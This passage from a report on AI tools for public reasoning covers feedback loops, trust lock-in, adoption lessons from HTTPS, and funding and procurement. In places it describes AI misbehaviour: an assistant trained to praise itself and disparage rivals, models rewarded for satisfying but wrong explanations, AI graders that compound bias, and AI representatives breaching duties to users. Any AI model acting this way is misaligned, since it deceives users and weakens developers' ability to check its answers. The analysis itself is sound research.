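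Adoption doesn't always take 18 months either. Within a year of the first AI-written Community Notes, X's own AI writer was producing over half of the notes shown, and readers didn't have to install or learn anything. Adoption was slower for the American Arbitration Association's service, which both sides of a dispute must choose. Adoption is therefore likely to be much faster where one platform can decide for everyone than where many people have to decide separately.

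### Feedback loops and the forces that correct them

If the fourth premise holds, a temporary gap could lead to a lasting loss. Forethought starts from a general feedback loop in which people who reason well can recognise what would improve their reasoning, while people who reason badly may reject it. Its examples are the Scientific Revolution, in which good methods helped people find better ones, and cults that cut members off from friends who might question the group.

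AI adds two feedback loops. Models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, so false claims in one generation's output can reappear in the next. Early systems also shape what users expect. If people get used to assistants that never express doubt, a company selling a more candid one may struggle to find customers.

Forethought accepts that several forces work against these loops. Distorting public beliefs has always taken many willing helpers, and worse distortion provokes more opposition. People and institutions also adapt, for example by losing trust in bad sources and finding new ways to check claims. People are not infinitely suggestible, and foreign news or direct experience can contradict a false picture. There is also an upper limit on what people can know, because some things are too complex or uncertain.

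AI could weaken most of these forces. A propagandist with enough software needs fewer helpers, so fewer people can refuse to take part. AI changes conditions much faster than institutions can adapt at human speed. Someone who gets all their foreign news through one slanted assistant has lost an outside check. Forethought suspects that runaway decline is more likely than runaway improvement, although it has not studied the difference closely.

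A feedback loop alone doesn't produce permanent damage. Suppose that 5 per cent of the claims in circulation are false, that each generation of models adds 2 percentage points, and that checkers then remove a fifth of all false claims. The share of false claims would rise and level off at 8 per cent, or at 18 per cent if checkers removed only a tenth. The decline would reinforce itself only if checking got weaker as errors spread, perhaps because the checkers rely on the same models. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening.

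*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how such a trap could arise even with accurate AI advice and no manipulation. In its economic model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and the effort of learning produces both. For example, a café owner who works through a lease learns what to sign and something about leases that other owners can use. If an AI agent reads the lease instead, the owner may get better terms, but other owners don't gain that knowledge.

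Each person ignores this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. If people readily cut their effort when given good advice, the model has two long-run outcomes, one with plenty of shared knowledge and one with none. More accurate personal advice makes the bad outcome more likely, and beyond a certain accuracy no other outcome is possible. Better pooling of what people have learned always helps.

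Acemoglu and colleagues point to falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia pages about topics that ChatGPT covers well. Those declines fit the model but don't show a collapse. If AI can generate some new knowledge, some general knowledge survives even in the bad outcome. The model gives more support to tools that pool evidence, such as context notes and claim tracing, than to personal assistants, which could worsen the problem if they replace users' own learning.

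There is also a political reason to start early. People are more willing to back a new method of finding the truth before they know what it will show about them, because most expect it to confirm what they already believe. Forethought suggests that a party may oppose a reliability tracker once the party's leader has received a poor score.

On balance, the evidence supports the premise that damage to public reasoning probably makes repair slower and more expensive. The stronger premise of permanent lock-in, in which repair becomes impossible, is still a guess.

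### What targeted work could change

Forethought lists several ways to make a tool available sooner. Researchers can collect the data it will need, such as a set of identified mistakes for training an assistant that helps people avoid bad decisions. They can write tests for developers to aim at, improve the software around a model, or persuade companies and governments to devote computing power to the tool. They can also remove obstacles unrelated to AI, such as a confusing interface.

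Even a short speed-up could matter if it meant that a defence arrived before the threat. If a new method of forgery were due in month 12 and its detector in month 14, finishing the detector three months sooner would put it first. Finishing it only one month sooner would still leave people facing the forgeries for a month without a detector.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sets out the main reasons to doubt the case for building early. A company might have built the same tool anyway, or might cut its investment once a charity had paid for one. A new generation of AI can also make earlier work useless, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that a short-lived gain is worth having if it comes at a critical moment. It recommends unprofitable tools, and general resources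 such as good datasets, over software written for one model.

This is a sound way to choose projects, but a funder can't use it to estimate how much time a project would gain. Forethought gives no example where someone measured how many months sooner a defence arrived because of outside effort. Several projects from a 2025 fellowship have continued, some with further support. This shows that people can start such work, but not that they produced defences sooner than the market would have.

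### Trust lock-in

Early tools could do lasting harm if people come to rely on bad ones. Trust lock-in occurs when people keep using a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, because they already rely on it. Suppose ten million people use a mediocre fact-checking assistant when a more accurate one appears. Many will ask their current assistant whether the new one is any good. If the current assistant's maker has trained it to praise itself and disparage rivals, they may never switch.

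In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) imagines this happening across a whole society. Each political camp has its own reasoning assistant, while academics and hedge funds use a more accurate one that is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. At first the accurate assistant wins bets against the others. The others then learn to match it on short-term facts, and build worldviews in which the remaining bets are invalid or impossible to settle. Gooen calls the story speculative fiction, so it isn't evidence that this will happen, but it describes how a tool could keep its users' trust even when it loses fair tests.

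Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first no matter when the work starts, and that if people who worry about lock-in stay away, someone less careful will get that advantage. It also wants outsiders to be able to inspect how tools work and measure how they behave, so that people can use evidence to settle disputes over which tool deserves trust.

The first reply is in tension with the premise that markets are slow. If no company is about to build a tool, a charity that rushes one out creates an incumbent where there would have been none. The reply is stronger where companies are already competing, as they are over AI fact-checking. Inspection helps in both cases, but only if people act on the results. *AI for Cultural Enlightenment* describes a circular problem in which people need fairly good standards of reasoning to recognise a tool that would improve those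 standards. Builders can lower the risk of trust lock-in by letting users take their data and settings to a rival. With that protection, the risk is a reason to start carefully, but not a good reason to wait.

### Epistemic misalignment

A tool can also mislead its users on hard questions even if it deserves their trust on easy ones. Developers improve a tool by rewarding good answers, so they need a way to recognise them. When they can't check whether an answer is true, they may reward something that resembles truth. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If developers reward explanations that feel clarifying, for instance, the tool may learn to give satisfying explanations that are wrong.

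Forethought thinks this danger varies greatly between tools. Forecasting is fairly safe because events eventually show whether most forecasts were right, though long-range forecasts carry the danger too. Fact-checking falls in between. Research on concepts is the most exposed, and mistakes there could be very serious. For example, people may one day have to decide whether some AI systems are conscious, and a subtly misleading tool could lead them to mistreat beings that can suffer or to give great power to machines that feel nothing.

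Using AI to check AI may not solve this. Suppose a grading model overrates confident answers by 2 points out of 100, and each new grader learns from the one before. After ten rounds, the bias will shrink to 0.2 points if each round removes a fifth of it, but grow to about 12 points if each round adds a fifth. Without an independent source of truth, developers may not know whether the bias is shrinking or growing.

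Forethought has no solution. It recommends studying how current tools fail, developing better tests, and looking for training methods that we have some reason to think lead towards the truth. These are good reasons to do more research, but they do little to justify wide release. This objection limits the argument more than any other. It barely weakens the case for tools that trace sources or score short-term forecasts, but tools that advise on moral or philosophical questions should probably stay experimental until someone can show that they track the truth.

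### Manipulation may improve faster than judgement

AI learns fastest from feedback that is quick and easy to collect. Developers can get such feedback on persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Finding out whether those people moved closer to the truth takes longer, and on some questions nobody can tell. Training with ordinary methods could therefore improve AI's ability to manipulate people more than its ability to protect them from manipulation.

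METR's latest results fit this pattern. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models' designs were close to METR's standard, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

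One reply is that most defensive work doesn't require wisdom. A commenter on Forethought's essay argues that working out what is true largely involves checking, such as following citations and comparing claims with their sources. AI can do this cheaply, and others can verify the result. The commenter also thinks getting people to care about accuracy may be an even larger problem, which better checking would not solve.

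For judgement itself, the objection is a reason to change how developers train AI. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* argues that training on easily measured goals won't by itself produce the reasoning tools people need, and that there may be only 6 to 12 months between a huge increase in AI labour and superintelligence. Better training could also be dangerous, because it might make AI more capable in general. A commenter on Ben's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* raises this possibility by asking whether AI would first have to learn from as little data as humans do. The imbalance is therefore a strong reason to begin with checking tools, and a reason not to assume that better judgement will arrive in time.

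### Waiting for AI to build the tools

If AI will soon write the software cheaply, money spent on programmers now may be wasted. Recent evidence strengthens this objection. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027. METR's estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

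Making software easier to build doesn't make people adopt it faster. Suppose a team could build a tool in six months starting now, or AI could build it in two weeks starting a year from now. If adoption then takes 18 months, the tool would be fully adopted 24 months from now if work starts immediately, or 30 and a half months from now if it waits. Waiting saves most of the building work but leaves people without full protection for another six and a half months.

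Finnveden adds in *Project ideas* that AI may become good enough to cause these problems before it becomes good at solving them. Automated development would also help manipulators. Forethought notes that building a good misinformation tracker currently takes expert and editorial judgement, which responsible groups tend to have more of. If computing power became the main requirement, anyone with enough money could build one that looked just as good.

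The objection does justify putting off some work, such as an expensive, polished interface, because AI will probably build a better one soon. But work that moves at human speed needs to start now. Forethought's examples include collecting people's judgements about wise decisions and recording how researchers discuss a problem. AI could later use these judgements and records to build better tools.

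### Speeding up AI in general

Some people who worry about AI object to any work that might make it advance faster, including work on defences. Forethought answers that the effect depends on the application. A negotiation tool could speed up AI progress by attracting investment or slow it by drawing talented people away from core research, but either effect would probably be very small. Tools that automate research could have a larger effect, because methods that work in one field may spread to others. Building these tools early is worthwhile only if the benefit of having them sooner outweighs the harm of having less time to prepare for advanced AI.

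A rough calculation supports this distinction. Suppose a project brought a defence forward by six months and AI as a whole by one week. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, the extra week would make the tasks AI could handle on any given date about 4.5 per cent longer, while over six months the length of those tasks would more than triple. The project would probably be worthwhile. If it instead brought general progress forward by two months, the tasks would be about 47 per cent longer, and whether the project was worthwhile would depend on how much danger the defence removed.

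The objection is therefore weak against context notes, records of where a claim came from and most negotiation aids, but much stronger against new training methods meant to make AI reason better about everything. Forethought says one advantage of speeding up a useful application is that nobody else has to agree to it. But that also means a group that misjudges the risks could go ahead alone, so projects to develop these training methods should have outside review before they start.

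## What it takes for people and institutions to adopt the tools

Starting early helps only if people use the tools. Forethought points out that many of them are most valuable when they reach a lot of people, but that most people won't care enough to look for them. For example, a reliability tracker that deterred one false claim might save a million people £1 each, but none of them would pay £5 for it.

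Adoption depends on four conditions: someone has to want the tool, it has to deserve its users' trust, it has to be available in products people already use, and someone has to pay for it.

### How encryption spread across the web

Web encryption is one of the few protections that have reached almost everyone, including people who had never heard of it. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the system browsers use to fetch web pages, stops anyone between the reader and the website from reading or altering the page. To use it, a website needs a certificate from a trusted organisation confirming that the site's operator controls its address.

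Before 2015, getting the certificate a website needs for HTTPS was usually complicated manual work and often expensive, and many people doubted that they needed it at all. Only 39 per cent of page loads used HTTPS, according to *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (Let's Encrypt, 2025). Let's Encrypt, a service run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, began giving certificates away and automated the process of obtaining them.

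ISRG (2025) credits five initial sponsors, including Mozilla and Cisco, with getting the service started. IdenTrust, a certificate company and another of the five, vouched for the service's certificates, so most existing browsers accepted them from the beginning. The website builders Squarespace and Shopify later added the service to their own products, so their customers didn't have to set it up themselves.

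Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of pages Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020. The worldwide figure for Firefox rose from below 30 to around 80 per cent in about five years. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) doesn't claim all the credit for Let's Encrypt. Browser makers were also pushing websites to switch in those years, so it is hard to say how much Let's Encrypt's free certificates contributed.

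Progress then levelled off, and Google turned to default settings. In 2022 it let Chrome users choose to be warned before opening any unencrypted page. In 2026 it turned the warning on by default, first for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's stronger security mode and then, in October, for everyone. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced the change.

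To see how often the warning would interrupt people, Google had first tried it on a small share of users. The median user saw fewer than one a week, and 95 per cent saw fewer than three. Chrome limited the number by not repeating warnings about sites a person visits regularly and not warning about addresses on private networks, where the danger is smaller. Google also asked companies responsible for much of the unencrypted traffic to switch to encrypted connections before the change.

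People could tolerate a default browser warning on pages without HTTPS only because nearly all pages already used it. Far fewer photographs have signed records, so a similar warning on photographs without them would interrupt people constantly, though the new labelling laws may change this.

The comparison is limited because a browser can check whether a connection is encrypted, but there is often no such test for whether a newspaper column is misleading. A valid certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest, since a site that steals passwords can have one.

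Let's Encrypt's history also shows a privacy risk for tools that check every page. Browsers used to check with the service whether a site's certificate was still valid, and at the start of 2025 it was handling more than four billion of these requests a day. Each one could reveal which site someone was visiting. Aas says Let's Encrypt never kept this information, but it closed the system in August 2025 because other certificate providers might keep it, or a government might compel them to. Context notes for the whole web would carry the same risk if the browser sent every page address to a server. For popular pages, the browser could instead download notes in bulk and match them on the user's device.

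### Four routes to users

Forethought suggests that a "guardian angel" against manipulation might sell to people who buy antivirus software. A billion people have chosen Chrome's stronger security mode, which is free and takes a click or two in a browser they already have. This shows that many people will accept protection on those terms, but it is much weaker evidence that they would find, install and pay for a separate product.

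People notice when a virus locks their files, which helps sell antivirus software. Protection from manipulation lacks this selling point because someone who has been skilfully manipulated may notice nothing. A tool that catches fraudulent payment requests would probably be the easiest kind to sell, since victims of fraud usually discover the loss.

Even installing a tool may not change much. In a trial, NewsGuard's browser extension had no detectable average effect on how much unreliable news people read. The researchers chose who would install the extension, so the trial also can't show how many people would install it unprompted.

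Putting a tool inside a platform avoids most of these barriers to adoption. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a bot whose notes on X got more than 700,000 views in three weeks, even though Young called the bot mediocre and X sent it only a very small fraction of eligible posts.

Even when a platform carries corrections, a particular one may not appear. Most notes on X, for example, are never displayed. The platform's owner can also stop carrying them. Google announced in 2025 that it would stop highlighting fact-checks in its search results. An expert quoted in RMIT's *The Repost #05* (2025) linked platforms' wider cuts to safety work to a political climate in which companies could present the cuts as a defence of free speech.

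A tool can also reach the public through experts. Forethought compares this to weather satellites, which improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. If an editor uses a citation checker before publication, every reader of the article benefits. Forethought also names as likely early users peer reviewers and legislative staff, who already spend much of their time checking claims and would notice the time saved.

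Replication Radar, a tool by Rhea Karty, looks for warning signs across a whole field of research, such as small samples and groups of authors who mostly cite one another. Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* reports that, using only data from before psychology's replication crisis, the tool detected most of the papers involved in the crisis, in which many well-known results could not be reproduced. An editor would also need to know how many sound papers the tool flagged, but Cosmos gives no figure.

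Public bodies can get a tool adopted by buying it or requiring its use. This route suits oversight and monitoring tools, which benefit many people who would never buy them, but it is slow and gives officials a say in how the tools work. Selling to consumers suits products that save the buyer money, such as an AI representative that negotiates a lease. Context notes and source tracing mostly help people other than the buyer, so they probably need a platform, a browser or a profession to adopt them.

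### Earning trust

Young published the bot's code, and X publishes its scoring formula. Few readers will examine either, but specialists can, and their findings can reach everyone else. Specialists can learn much less from open code when the tool relies on a closed language model, because the bias may be in the model. Such a tool therefore needs other evidence of reliability. One reader of a Forethought essay argued that people would trust only a model whose training data was entirely public, but that seems too strict, since people rely on doctors and accountants without knowing everything they have read.

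An audit trail provides some of that evidence by recording the sources and steps behind an answer. The Poynter Institute's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* is a public page that shows an AI note writer at work every day. A reader who thinks a note is wrong can look for the step where the bot made a mistake, which is easier than judging a verdict given without explanation.

People can also trust a tool more than the evidence warrants. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note on X that wrongly claimed a clip of crowds in Boston, broadcast by the television channel MSNBC, dated from 2017. The clip was recent. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted. People evidently trusted the note because it looked like a Community Note, even though it hadn't passed the checks that make notes worth trusting.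 Proposed notes should therefore look different from approved ones, even in a screenshot.

Pilot projects let a tool build a track record before much depends on it. Forethought suggests starting AI negotiation with questions such as the office temperature. It also proposes having an AI arbitrator decide real cases alongside a human whose ruling is binding, so the software's mistakes would harm nobody.

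A short pilot provides limited evidence that an AI arbitrator is reliable. If the arbitrator makes no serious mistakes in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. After 300 cases without a serious mistake, the limit would be about 1 per cent. These figures assume that later cases resemble those in the pilot. People have little reason to forge evidence in a dispute over an office thermostat, so an arbitrator that handles such disputes well may still fail when someone would gain by cheating.

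Independent evaluators can test tools whose makers have an interest in the result, but they need money too. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, discloses the large donations it receives so that outsiders can look for conflicts of interest. Epoch's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million donation from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch learned the value of disclosure after OpenAI paid for its mathematics test FrontierMath and some mathematicians wrote problems for it without knowing who was paying.

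### Who should run the tools

AI companies have the models, computing power and users. They also have reasons to keep people engaged and protect their reputations, which could affect many small design decisions. States can require institutions to hand over records and can fund services that never make a profit. But a government that ran the main fact-checking service could use it against its critics.

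Charities have less reason to flatter users or protect politicians. They can also run very large services, as Let's Encrypt did when it served 762 million websites by the end of 2025. It could reach that scale because software issues each certificate automatically under fixed rules. But language models cost money every time they run, and Poynter's page asks readers for donations because tokens are expensive.

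A medium-sized charity could probably afford a simple AI writer for a single platform. Forethought estimates a cost of $0.01 to $0.10 per post, so covering the roughly 24,400 posts a day on X's largest list for AI writers would cost about $89,000 to $890,000 a year. A thorough writer would cost more.

Donors may also forget to support free infrastructure that works so smoothly that nobody thinks about it, a problem ISRG knows well. A context layer built into a browser could lose its funding for the same reason.

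Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on evaluating tools, which can be cheaper than building them. This seems sensible if the evaluators can test the product people actually use and publish bad results without the maker's permission. Their results would matter more if users could easily switch to a better tool.

Control can stay concentrated even after a platform opens to outside developers. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the visible notes on X. Indicator describes the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By June, X's own AI writer alone was producing about half of the visible notes. Either it had overtaken the outside developers within weeks, or one of the eight anonymous accounts already belonged to X. Platforms could require AI writers to disclose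 who runs and pays for them, and could cap any one operator's share of the notes.

### What funders paid for and what lasted

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations, supported 30 fellows for 12 weeks in 2025. Its announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000, probably $750,000 to $1.5 million in total. Fellows were to build prototypes and present them to potential funders, and the foundation said it might help some of them launch organisations.

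The foundation also helped fund Young's bot, which has one of the clearest records of reaching the public. According to Young, it wrote the first AI note that X's raters approved, and Young doubted that the work would have happened without the foundation and another donor, Jaan Tallinn. The grants showed that the idea worked, but they didn't secure a lasting independent alternative to the platform. After those 700,000 views, Young was still planning to raise money for an organisation to continue the work, and by the following summer X's own writer dominated.

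The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that funds AI projects meant to strengthen human judgement, makes smaller and more numerous grants. In May 2025 it launched a $1 million truth-seeking programme with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. The institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* names 27 people. *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* adds 24 more, some of them on a general track. Each of the 24 received $1,000 to $10,000 and had 90 days to build a prototype. In 2026 the institute chose 80 further projects, 33 of them on the truth-seeking track.

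Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* features six earlier projects. Three led to research papers, two of the grantees went on to start companies, and one received a fellowship. Cosmos picked these six from more than a hundred to attract new applicants, so they can't show how a typical project turned out. One of the companies makes Wondering, a learning app that reached second place on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products. That ranking shows a burst of interest but doesn't measure continued use, and Cosmos's accounts give no numbers of regular users for any of these projects.

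A team of grantees at Oxford built Consider, a chatbot that takes the opposing side on moral questions people are afraid to discuss. When the team showed it to experts in philosophy, psychology and other fields, even they instinctively tried to win the argument instead of using the chatbot to reflect. A tool can therefore be popular for a reason that has little to do with its purpose.

Small grants seem to work well for producing prototypes and drawing people into the field, but 90 days is too short to win users, fix mistakes and build a record that deserves trust. At $10,000 each, all 80 of the 2026 projects would cost $800,000, less than 4 per cent of Epoch's October donation. A funder who wants lasting tools could make fewer, multi-year grants and tie later payments to independent tests or continued use.

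Government grants can be larger but depend on politics. The US National Science Foundation began funding tools against misinformation in 2021 under a programme on trust in communication. In April 2025 it said it would no longer fund misinformation work that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech, and it cancelled existing grants for reasons unrelated to how well the funded tools worked.

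### Adoption by governments

Forethought expects companies to adopt coordination tools before governments do, because companies gain directly from faster deals. Without deliberate effort, the tools might help wealthy organisations bargain while diplomats and whole societies go on working as before.

Buying AI is difficult for a public body because models change faster than it can agree a contract. If a contract names a particular model and takes 18 months to agree, that model may be several generations old when it is delivered. The body could instead specify a test based on its own past cases and let the supplier change models as long as each new one passes. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

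Procurement rules can also set standards for honesty. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A government that buys a lot of software can improve it by demanding accuracy. But the order also gave the administration influence over what counts as neutral, so an outside body should design and run the tests that models must pass.

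Staff need enough skill to judge the results. Suppose an American inspector general is reviewing 50,000 withheld documents, of which 1,000 should have been released. A tool that found 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would flag 3,350 documents. Only 27 per cent of the flags would be right, but the staff would have 93 per cent fewer documents to read.

Finding what the tool missed is harder. About 100 wrongly withheld documents would remain among the 46,650 it had cleared, so a random sample of 1,000 cleared documents would contain only about two. Staff who didn't know this might check 200, find nothing wrong and conclude that the tool was almost perfect. An oversight body therefore needs at least a few people who understand sampling, as well as investigators who know the records.

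The law determines which records the tool can read. Inspectors general already have a legal right to their agencies' records, but permission to read a confidential file doesn't necessarily include permission to send it to an AI company. In Forethought's proposed pilot, the tool would run inside the inspector general's own secure system, so no document would leave it. Tax, medical and classified records have their own restrictions.

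A law giving an oversight body continuous access would have to specify which records the agency must deposit, who may query the system, how long it keeps the data, and the penalty for altering a record before depositing it. Forethought expects agencies to resist, and thinks voluntary pilots with existing oversight bodies could build support. It also suggests a tracker that compares agencies' public claims with published budgets and statistics. An outside group could build this now without any agency's permission, and if it worked well, it would strengthen the case for access to confidential files.

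### What each kind of defence still lacks

Among epistemic tools, context notes are closest to meeting all four conditions, but on X they depend on a single company for both their place in a popular product and most of their funding. Source tracing and reliability tracking have no such place and no obvious source of steady funding, though demand from journalists, investors and researchers could support early versions. Personal assistants have a place because many people already use chatbots, but few users can tell whether their assistant is honest, and many prefer one that flatters them.

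Demand is strongest for AI representatives, because users expect them to save money or time, and many participants in Anthropic's trial market said they would pay for one. The main obstacle is that users have too little reason to trust them, since the models in Liu's tests often breached their duties and the law seldom requires a provider to be loyal to the user. Representatives also need access to the shops and services where they would act, and the courts have not yet settled whether they may have it. Payment is less of an obstacle, as long as it comes from users and not from sellers' commissions.

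Coordination aids need several parties to agree to use them. If each side of a dispute had a 30 per cent chance of accepting an AI arbitrator, and the two decisions were independent, the chance of both accepting would be 9 per cent. Deliberation tools depend less on such agreement, because a council can choose one for a whole town, but officials must be willing to act on the results. Confidential monitoring also lacks commercial funding, and rivals with no third party they both trust would need more secure hardware than is now available.

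Standard contract terms could spread AI arbitration as default settings spread encryption, because the parties would choose the arbitrator before a dispute arose. Courts would have to enforce the rulings. Anyone offered these terms would also need a real chance to refuse them, since a landlord who put the clause in every lease could make AI arbitration common without any tenant having a reason to trust it.
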